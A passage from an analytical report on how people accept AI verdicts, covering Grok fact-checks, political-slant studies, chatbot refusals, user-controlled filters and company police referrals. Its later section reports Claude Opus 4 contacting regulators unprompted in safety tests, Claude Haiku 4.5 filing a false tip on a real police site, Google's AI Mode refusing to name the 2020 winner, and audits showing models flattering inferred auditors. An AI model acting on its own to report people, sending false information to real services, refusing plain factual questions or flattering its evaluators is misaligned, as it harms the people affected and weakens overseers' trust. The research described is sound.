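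Many users argue with Grok when it doesn't support them. Users treated Grok as an adversary in 12.2 percent of interactions. Some accused it of serving left-wing ideology or the mainstream media, often after it had rejected a conspiracy theory, and others called it a mouthpiece for Musk. Users whose profiles expressed patriotism and conservatism were among the most likely both to enlist Grok as an advocate and to fight with it. They evidently find its verdicts useful in a dispute but don't feel bound by them.

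The experiments provide better evidence that people are persuaded by what a chatbot tells them, because they measured opinions before and after, or compared people who saw a fact-check with people who didn't. But they don't show that users on X respond the same way. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to talk to the chatbot before they could continue, whereas someone on X can ignore the answer or never return to read it. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users believed Grok's answers.

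None of these studies examined whether Grok should have the authority to settle a dispute. People can ask it without risking much because its answer has few consequences. X doesn't remove the post or show it to fewer people, and hardly anyone else reads the reply. In the sample collected by Bobek and colleagues, half of Grok's replies had been viewed 44 times or fewer.

If X had instead hidden every post that Grok judged false, it would have hidden more than 9,000 posts in Wack and Warren's sample, each after a single reader's question and without its author requesting the verdict. Many of the people who asked would probably object too, given the preference gap that Appel and colleagues found. Someone can believe Grok's answer that a post is false and still want the post to stay up.

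## Chatbots that answer or avoid political questions

Grok gives a clear verdict to most people who ask it about a post. Other chatbots are often more guarded about politics, and their developers decide how guarded they are. A chatbot can respond to a political question by taking a side, giving the evidence, describing the main positions or declining to answer. The table shows each response to a question of fact, a question of values and a question that mixes the two.

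| Choice | Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | Should the US abolish the death penalty? | Should voters have to show photo ID? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a side | Joe Biden won. | Yes, because the state should never kill. | Yes, because it protects confidence in elections. |
| Give the evidence | Biden won 306 electoral votes and Donald Trump won 232. | Research has not established whether executions deter murder. | Impersonation at polling places is very rare, and ID laws seem to have had little effect on turnout. |
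| Describe the positions | Most people think Biden won, but others think Trump did. | Supporters stress justice for victims, and opponents stress the risk of killing an innocent person. | Supporters stress security, and opponents stress the burden on people without ID. |
| Decline | I can't discuss elections. | I don't give opinions on political issues. | Please ask your state's election office. |

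No single choice suits all three questions. The evidence settles who won the 2020 election, so describing the positions would mislead people. Google's Gemini made a similar mistake in February 2024, when a user asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more and it said that was up to the individual. Evidence can inform an answer on the death penalty but can't settle it. A good answer on photo ID would state the facts firmly and let readers weigh security against access.

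Giving the evidence isn't automatically neutral either, because someone has to choose which evidence to include. An answer on the death penalty that mentions exonerated prisoners but not victims' families favors one side, even if every sentence in it is true.

### How Americans rate the slant of chatbots

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge the political slant of chatbots' answers. The researchers put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 language models from eight companies. The participants then compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and made 180,126 judgments in all, about 18 each.

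*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which people rated as close to neutral. Models from Musk's company xAI had the second strongest, although Musk promotes them as unbiased. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that when the researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok had the strongest perceived slant.

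Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did, but in the later round even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models. This agreement is the most useful part of the study. Republicans might have reported a slant simply because they disliked the answers, but Democrats had no such reason.

As a remedy, the researchers tested instructing the models to be neutral. Without this instruction, an answer about the death penalty from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolition on the grounds that everyone deserves a second chance. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that American states remain divided. People rated neutral answers as less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), from the researchers'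 own Polarization Research Lab, reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. Republicans' interest in using the models also rose modestly.

Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people chose the chatbot that shared their politics, but they could choose only between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. Many might have picked a neutral chatbot if the researchers had offered one, so the two results may not conflict.

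Neutral answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance". An operator could add such words to an answer that leaves out the best argument for one side, and readers who don't know the argument wouldn't notice. The study shows how to make answers seem fair to both parties, which is valuable, but unfair answers can also give that impression. Hall himself calls neutrality "not a panacea", partly because it can favor the status quo.

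### Perceived and measured slant

Perceived slant is the political lean that readers see in a chatbot's answer, while measured slant is the lean that shows up in a test, such as a political quiz or a count of how often the chatbot picks each party's candidates. The two can differ widely, and so can two measurements of the same chatbot.

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots with two quizzes that people use to find their place on the political spectrum. The researchers told the chatbots to pick one of the listed answers and repeated the instruction up to five times if a chatbot refused. A year later, the research studio Convovo asked Grok and an OpenAI model whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging (Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026)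 summarizes the results). Grok's apparent political leaning differs across these tests and the ratings by ordinary Americans.

| Test of Grok | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratings by Americans, late summer 2025 | The most left-leaning of the major models |
| Political Compass quiz, 2025 | Clearly further right than in earlier tests |
| Pew Research Center quiz, 2025 | "Establishment liberal" |
| Forced choice of midterm candidates, October 2026 | Republican in 92 percent of answers |

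Some of the disagreement comes from changes to Grok, since the tests covered different versions. But the two quizzes in the same study still placed Grok on opposite sides of its reputation. A single score for a chatbot's politics therefore means little without a description of the test.

OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers to Convovo, including in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI objected that the test used an interface for software developers and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A study of real accounts supports the objection. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions just before the November 2026 midterms. Of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, only two contained an outright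 recommendation.

Forcing a chatbot to choose between answers may reveal a political lean that it rarely expresses in ordinary use. That lean still matters for people who insist on an answer, because most of the chatbots Brookings tested gave one after one or two further requests.

The Princeton study of ChatGPT was mainly about its memory, which adapts answers to what a user has said before. Each participant asked every question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the answers from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans). They were not told which answers had used memory. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The overall effect of memory on slant was also small, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. These results are preliminary.

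But averages can hide large shifts. When a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for, one answer without memory scored 0, while one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. This kind of slant is hard for users to notice because an answer that leans toward their views may well seem neutral to them.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports an experiment with 30,990 responses from six models that varied only the apparent identity of the person asking. It argues that some of the left-wing slant in earlier audits came from models adapting to whoever seemed to be testing them. If so, these audits measure how a chatbot answers researchers, and it may answer voters differently.

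Other tests from 2026 still find a lean to the left. The Washington Post found in August that leading models consistently favored left-leaning arguments on divisive questions, according to WOAI's *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026). But *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) describes an analysis in which six chatbots handled political questions very differently from one another.

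Believing that a chatbot is slanted can change how people respond to it, whatever the tests find. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot persuaded participants less if they had first read a warning that it favored the other party. But in the study by He and colleagues, people who noticed a chatbot's politics themselves mostly listened to it anyway. A warning about bias may make people warier than noticing it themselves does, which would give politicians an easy way to discredit a chatbot whose answers they dislike.

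### The developers' own rules

Developers publish rules for how their models should handle politics. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be objective by default and give each view attention in proportion to its support. On moral questions, they should generally provide context without taking a stance, but should plainly call violations of fundamental human rights wrong. They must not steer users toward an agenda.

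Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. Under the constitution, Claude should use neutral terms, present balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself. If asked directly, it may acknowledge having a view but decline to share it. Claude should also avoid false balance and, when the evidence is clear, say so plainly, even when some people won't like it.

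xAI's published instructions for Grok 4, from 2025, concentrate on sources. On controversial subjects Grok should search for material that represents all sides. If a user demands a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok may ignore the demand and look for a nonpartisan one. Grok named candidates in Convovo's test anyway, but instructions written for the consumer app don't necessarily apply in the developer interface.

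Under all three sets of rules, a chatbot should name Biden as the winner in 2020 and avoid campaigning against the death penalty. Questions like photo ID are harder because the chatbot must first decide which parts the evidence has settled. The rules leave that decision to the model and, through its training, to the company. Hall wants developers to document when their models stay neutral by default and when they state a conclusion, so that outsiders can at least see which questions each company treats as settled.

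OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested their own models. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had scored its models' answers to about 500 prompts for five kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering one side more fully. It estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed any political bias, but most of ChatGPT's traffic has nothing to do with politics.

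Anthropic's test, published a month later, used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as to argue for the Democrats' health policy and then for the Republicans'. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 percent and Grok 4 96 percent.

Americans had rated Grok as the most left-leaning model a few months earlier. Both results can be right, because a chatbot may write equally good speeches for both parties on request and still lean left when answering open questions.

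Both companies used AI models, including their own, to grade the answers, although Anthropic also checked its results with GPT-5 as the grader. Hall considers this inadequate, because a model may share the bias it is supposed to detect, and because models' ratings often differ from those of real Americans. There is independent evidence for his doubt. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2.0 percent of far-right content. (The Princeton study is less exposed to this problem, because a judge that always leans one way would misjudge answers with and without memory alike.)

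Hall would instead let the public rate the answers. That would be more legitimate than companies rating their own models, and it is probably the best available test for value questions. But it would work badly for the question of who won the 2020 election. If enough people perceived "Biden won" as slanted, a developer that trained its model on their ratings would teach it to hedge about a fact. Hall recognizes this danger and accepts that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant.

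### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means putting accuracy first and acknowledging uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means not tilting answers toward what the order calls ideological dogmas, its main example being diversity, equity and inclusion.

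In December 2025, the White House budget office followed with guidance that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance relies mostly on documents from the seller, such as its usage policy and a description of the model, and on a way for users to report bad answers. It doesn't require agencies to run a particular test for bias.

In September 2026 the administration launched a chatbot, America.gov, which uses Grok and Gemini. In *Google AI Search Refuses To Say Who Won The 2020 Election*, Bode (2026), a fierce critic of the administration, accuses the chatbot of adding partisan propaganda to its answers and handling questions about the January 6 attack on the Capitol poorly. But he also found that it correctly names Biden as the winner of the 2020 election, contradicting the president.

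There is little sign that political pressure quickly moved the main commercial chatbots to the right. When Brookings tested them in the fall of 2025, only Grok, in which Musk had intervened directly, had shifted noticeably since earlier tests. After Grok called misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk apologized for the answer, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead.

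Critics argue that the order makes neutrality a political judgment. The government has to define ideology in order to ban it, and the order's examples include "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism". Informed people disagree about these concepts, and the examples come from only one side of American politics. Some of them also raise factual questions. If an official asks a chatbot why employers call back some applicants less often than others with the same qualifications, an accurate answer may have to discuss racial discrimination, but a cautious seller might train its model to avoid the subject. Brookings concludes that the White House is pressing for conservative values in the name of neutrality.

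Defenders can reply that the government is only setting terms for its own purchases, as any customer may. The order does not apply to private use, and it lets a model express ideological judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A seller can also comply by disclosing its instructions to the model. Defenders can add that the models were already slanted, and that without the order a few executives would keep choosing the slant for everyone. Even many Democrats perceived a left-wing slant, and Gemini had drawn historically inaccurate pictures of America's founders, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias.

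The reply justifies requiring neutrality better than it justifies this list of examples. The order could have required sellers to show that people from both parties found their models' answers fair, which would have addressed the same problem without calling one side's ideas dogma. Applying the order only to federal purchases also limits its reach less than it seems to, because training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust the version that everyone uses.

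### Chatbots that decline election questions

A developer can try to stay out of this conflict by having its chatbot decline to answer political questions. Gemini refused every question on the two quizzes in the Brookings study, with the stated reason that it has no political beliefs. Refusing is easy to defend when the question is about the chatbot's own opinions, but Google has also blocked questions about plain facts.

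On October 27, 2026, a week before the midterms, a user of the social network Bluesky posted screenshots in which AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, declined to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for reelection, and then who had won the 2020 presidential election. Katz (2026) confirmed in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that Google's separate Gemini app named Biden. AI Mode did answer people who connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada. A journalist in Britain got the right answer until she made her connection appear to come from the United States.

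Google's AI Mode would not say who won the 2020 election, and Google called the refusal a technical gap. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, objects that nobody outside the company can check that explanation. Bode saw only two possibilities, gross incompetence or "the coddling of fascism".

A clumsy filter probably caused the refusals. Nobody disputes when Murkowski's term ends, so her case suggests that Google had blocked American election questions in general before the midterms, and that the block also covered the 2020 result. But the critics had some reason to be suspicious, because the president denies that result and Google sells AI to his administration. A refusal gives users no reasoning to examine, so they have to guess at the operator's motive.

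None of the surveys described here measured what ordinary users think of these refusals, and the critics who write about them aren't typical users. The study by Westwood and his colleagues doesn't show what users think of refusals either, because the neutral answers that people trusted more still discussed the question.

Google's usual reason for declining political questions is the risk of error. Before Brazil's 2026 election, it restricted Gemini's answers about candidates and the election calendar to avoid spreading outdated or false information, according to Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026). In the United States, by contrast, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms, Nix reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026), published the same day as the Jornal Já article.

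The risk of error has fallen but not disappeared. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common questions about registering and voting. In late 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained errors. In early 2026, neither made any verifiable factual errors, but many answers left out something voters need or failed to direct them to the official state website. Nix cites a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. Just before the midterms, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

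When someone asks about a registration deadline, a short answer with a link to the state's website avoids most of the harm from both errors and refusals. The 2020 election result will not change, so the risk of outdated information is no reason to withhold it.

### Trust in chatbots as a source of news

Outside the United States, people's trust in chatbots depends heavily on whether they use them. The *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, from the Reuters Institute in Oxford, surveyed people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institute's larger Digital News Report includes a chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers dozens of countries. The table combines results from both surveys.

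| Who answered | What they were asked about | Percentage who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI for news, nine countries | The answers they get | 72 |
| Chatbot users, worldwide | News from chatbots | 44 |
| People who don't use chatbots, worldwide | News from chatbots | 17 |
| Everyone, worldwide | News from chatbots | 20 |
| Everyone, United Kingdom | Answers from chatbots | 6 |

The British figure comes from Press Gazette, which also reports that only 4 percent of people in Britain use chatbots for news, compared with 14 percent in South Korea. News use is generally higher in countries where people trust chatbots more. The surveys don't show whether trust leads to use or the reverse, and people who got bad answers may have stopped using chatbots and so no longer be counted in the 72 percent figure.

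Even regular users mostly use AI for reasons other than reliability. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by a co-author of the nine-country report, states that 64 percent of users chose speed and ease as a main reason for using AI, while only 21 percent said it was more reliable than other sources.

A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. People there may turn to a chatbot because they distrust their newspapers and broadcasters.

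## Assistants that refuse, filter or report

Assistants refuse requests on many subjects, including elections. Some may also block messages and calls to the user, and conversations with some may end up with the police. A refusal affects the user who asked for help, though someone with an election question can look up the answer elsewhere. A filter mostly affects people trying to reach the user, and a report affects someone who may not learn about it until the police contact them.

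### "I can't" and "I shouldn't"

A model may refuse because it lacks something it needs, such as today's gold price, or because its developer trained it not to help with certain things, such as breaking into a computer. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) compared reactions to these two kinds of refusal using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a request, read answers from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the answers in nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won.

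| Kind of answer | All comparisons | Against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38 | 27 |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30 | 25 |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16 | 13 |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8 | 4 |

People disliked both kinds of refusal, but ethical ones more. Pasch suggests they may resent being judged, but the two kinds of refusal also followed different requests. Someone who asks for today's gold price may not mind that a model can't provide it, especially if the other model's answer was made up. To isolate the effect of the reason, researchers would have to test refusals of the same request, showing some people "I can't" and others "I shouldn't".

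How often a refusal won also depended on the request. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as hate and violence, flagged only 30 percent of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. Refusals of flagged requests won 11 percent of their comparisons, compared with 7 percent for refusals of the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Both rates are low, but the judges were the people who had made the requests.

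Newer models usually give a moral reason for refusing. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. In 70 percent of the refusals, the model cited harm, illegality or impropriety. It gave no reason in 23 percent, cited its developer's rules in 6 percent and claimed to be unable to help in 1 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 4 percent or fewer.

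An operator that cared only about user satisfaction might therefore train its model to say "I can't" when it has actually been trained not to. This would present a decision as an inability, so users would have no reason to think there was anything to dispute.

### Explanations and partial help

Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, found that participants rated brief, unexplained refusals as the most frustrating and least useful, but generally liked refusals that steered them toward something else.

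Explanations help less if refusals are common. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions with answers from an AI system, some correct and some false. Depending on the group, the system also refused two questions, four or none. Some groups saw only that it was unable to answer, while others also saw that it had found too little or conflicting information.

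When the system refused twice, explaining the refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four times, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Refusing didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate, so participants apparently didn't take it as a sign that the system was careful.

Participants in Nahar's experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A developer that trains its model on satisfaction scores may therefore be rewarding it for making things up.

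People respond better to partial help. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to imagine a motive for a request and then rate the chatbot's response. A participant might imagine wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or wanting jokes to offend people with. The chatbot either refused flatly, refused with reasons, refused but offered related information, gave a vague partial answer or answered in full.

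Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial answers came second, lowering ratings for qualities such as helpfulness less than half as much as flat refusals did. Whether the response matched what participants expected mattered far more than their imagined motive.

Zheng and colleagues defined a partial answer as one that was deliberately vague and never mentioned that the chatbot was holding anything back, so a user might conclude that nothing more was known. Refusals that openly offered related information scored worse than these partial answers. If candor accounts for part of that difference, an operator should accept some loss of approval to be honest about what its model leaves out.

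A refusal can do more harm when the user is in distress. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate refusals in such conversations. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and the users 3.64. Both groups rated the long-term effects as better than the short-term ones. The samples were small, and the scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences.

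The wording of these refusals could be kinder. Li and colleagues found that about 40 percent of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm presented the request as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude, because people who are suicidal or self-harming often already feel ashamed. Li and colleagues did not measure how users reacted.

### Chatbots that guess who is asking

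Sometimes the operator judges the user as well as the request. In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that OpenAI was switching some of their conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system could do this for a single message if a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

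Users could not turn off the switching. One complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. The complaints show that some paying customers were angry, but not how many.

An operator may also guess a user's age, since it can treat adults and teenagers differently only if it can tell them apart. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to allow erotica for adults. Fortune (2025) reported that he said "We are not the elected moral police of the world" and promised to put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers.

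In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day it is active. When the estimate is uncertain, the system treats the user as a minor. An adult wrongly treated as a minor can correct the mistake by submitting a selfie or an identity document to a verification company.

Even an accurate system would restrict many adults. If a chatbot had a million users, a tenth of them minors, and the system correctly classified 95 percent of each group, it would restrict 95,000 minors and 45,000 adults. About a third of the people restricted would be adults. They would have to give up some privacy to prove their age, whereas a bank customer can clear up a blocked payment with one tap.

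On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working to give less practical information about weapons to users it predicts are under 18. Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that the limits would apply even to a question that "appears harmless". This would widen the consequences of a wrong guess about age. An adult hunter mistaken for a teenager could get a worse answer about a rifle without knowing why.

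Other limits in the same announcement apply regardless of age. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI therefore doesn't have to guess who is dangerous, but a historian can't get more detail by explaining why they need it. No survey described here asked adults mistaken for minors, or researchers affected by the new limits, whether they accept them.

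### Filters that follow the user's rules

An assistant can also judge other people's messages on the user's behalf. The simplest tool is a word filter, which hides every post containing a word on the user's list. It is easy to understand but crude. Someone who blocks "shooting" to avoid news of violence will also miss posts about basketball and photography.

Bluesky separates the judgment from the action. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the system, which works roughly as follows:

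1. A labeling service attaches a label such as "spam", "gore" or "nudity" to a post or an account.
2. The user's app collects the labels from every service the user subscribes to.
3. The app follows the user's settings for each label, which may be to show the post, cover it with a warning or hide it.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) explains that Bluesky's own moderation service is on by default, but anyone can start another one. A user who thinks Bluesky labels posts "rude" too readily can ignore that label and keep the others, so users who disagree about a post don't have to accept the same judgment.

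Users don't have this choice when moderation falls under national law. Bluesky also runs labeling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil, which apply to anyone who connects from those countries. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that users can't change the settings for these services, and that Bluesky doesn't list their labels the way it does for its main service.

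Survey evidence suggests that people like having control over moderation. *Take the Power Back* (2026) summarizes a study in which Jhaver and Zhang surveyed 984 American adults. Most preferred personal tools to platform-wide moderation for posts that violate norms, though the majority was slim for hate speech. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver et al., 2023) cites a survey of 983 American internet users, probably the same one, in which 52.4 percent preferred a personal setting to the platform's default.

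The close result makes sense because a personal filter protects only the person who uses it. If someone posts a false accusation against a teacher, the teacher can hide the post, but parents at the school will still see it. Personal settings work well for swearing or gore, where the main harm is to the person looking. But they take work, and people who receive a lot of abuse have the most settings to manage.

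Google's Pixel phones, and iPhones since September 2025, can screen calls in a similar way. They answer a call from an unknown number, ask who is calling and why, and show the reply before the owner decides whether to pick up. Only the owner has chosen this. A hospital calling from an unfamiliar number has to get through the screening first, and a confused elderly relative may hang up. The evidence on personal filters comes from their users and does not cover the people they keep out.

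### Filters written in plain language

Language models let people describe what they want to avoid instead of listing words, but many people start with only a vague idea of what to describe. *Promptimizer* (2025) explains that they may struggle to write a rule but can often judge an example quickly, and that they learn what they want by seeing the filter make mistakes.

Designers have tried to keep the user in charge. *PILOT* (2025) describes a system in which a user might ask for less football. A language model turns the request into a rule that lowers the rank of football posts, and the user reviews and approves the rule. The model's instructions forbid it to rank or judge posts itself. But the rules can refer to topics, and a language model decides which topics each post is about, including topics the post never names, so a model still decides which posts count as football.

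A model may also change what the user asked for. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) presents a system that turns complaints into precise rules on two Chinese platforms, Zhihu and Xiaohongshu. Its instructions treat "Block anime" as too broad and suggest a rule against sexually suggestive or vulgar anime instead. The narrower rule would suit someone who complained after seeing one lewd picture, but not someone who is tired of anime.

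*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a log of instructions that the user can later edit, strengthen or weaken. A list of hidden posts would be just as useful, because people can't correct mistakes they never see. No trial described here has tested whether people keep such a filter after learning that it hid something they needed, which would be a good test of acceptance.

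### Reports by models, in tests and by accident

Reporting someone to the authorities is the most serious action an assistant or its operator can take based on a judgment. The best-known cases differ in who decided to report and whether the report was real.

| Case | Setting | Who decided | Did real police or regulators receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Simulated companies in safety tests | The model | No |
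| Claude Haiku 4.5, July 2026 | A test on live websites | The model | Yes, once |
| OpenAI's referrals, July to September 2026 | Users' conversations | The company | Yes, more than 200 times |
| Anthropic's referrals, 2026 | Users' conversations | The company | Yes, at least twice |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes contacted authorities or journalists in tests. This happened when the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing, had access to tools such as email, and had instructions to act boldly. In one test, the model found signs that a fictional drug company had falsified trial data, and it wrote to regulators through a simulated email system.

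Many developers and commentators were alarmed that software they paid for might inform on them. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, who had described the behavior on X, deleted his post because people were taking it out of context. He said the behavior was not a feature of Claude and could not happen in normal use. Theo Browne, an outside developer, soon ran a test that produced similar behavior in other companies' models.

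The critics had a good argument even though no real report had been sent. The model has only the files it is given, and someone could plant false ones to frame a colleague. It also had to decide what was bad enough to report, which is a moral judgment rather than rule enforcement. Participants in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues were less willing to leave that kind of decision to AI. But the outcry is evidence only of public reaction, and it doesn't show how most people would feel if an AI system reported a real fraud that was endangering patients.

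In the Philadelphia case, on July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a real police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form there indicating that it might have information about a case, although it had none.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably took up little of detectives' time. The police still called the delay unacceptable. The Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

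The Philadelphia tip resulted from a failure to keep a test away from the public. Claude Haiku 4.5 had not concluded that anyone was guilty of murder, so the tip was not a verdict, unlike the simulated report about the drug company. An assistant that can fill in any web form can send a report by accident, and a rule about when to report crimes won't prevent that.

### Companies that refer users to the police

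Companies also report users deliberately. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its systems send conversations about harming others to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Some users were upset to learn that staff might read their conversations.

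The next major dispute was over OpenAI's decision not to report a user to the police. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. It had not told the police because it saw no credible or imminent plan. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI said it would make its criteria for police referrals more flexible.

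OpenAI also faces pressure in court. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him. A company that doesn't report a user before an attack may face lawsuits and pressure from ministers, while its wrongful reports may never make the news. It therefore has a reason to report too many people, much as banks have a reason to close accounts on suspicion.

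OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. To judge whether OpenAI reports too often or too rarely, outsiders would also need to know how many conversations the reviewers read, how many referrals the police found credible, and how many sent officers to the home of someone harmless.

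Anthropic has reported users as well. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In another case, a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa (2026) objects in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company made both referrals within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. Most people would probably accept that a company may report a threat against its staff, but Anthropic's personal stake in the San Francisco case makes it harder for it to claim neutrality.

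Users may not realize that a conversation could reach the police. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules may lose access or "experience other penalties", which could cover almost anything. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary may describe acts they would never commit, and a person with violent thoughts who fears a report may stop asking for help. But a potential victim would want the company to report the threat.

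No survey described here asked users where the threshold should be, and none sought the views of people whom a company had reported. Those people have less protection than most others who face an imposed verdict, because they can't override a report and an appeal to the company comes too late once the police have acted. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The most useful thing it could include is figures on mistaken referrals.

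## Which explanation fits the cases

The cases involving reports to the police provide no evidence about whether people accept the verdicts, but the other cases provide enough to compare eight explanations. People might accept a verdict because they can check later whether it was right, they share the gatekeeper's goal, it benefits them, or they asked for it. They might also accept it because errors don't fall mainly on their own group, they can override or appeal it, they agree with it, or they never notice it.

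| Person and verdict | Can check it later | Shares the goal | Benefits | Asked for it | Errors spread evenly | Can override or appeal | Agrees | Rarely notices | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web user, malware warning | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Usually | No | Mostly obeyed |
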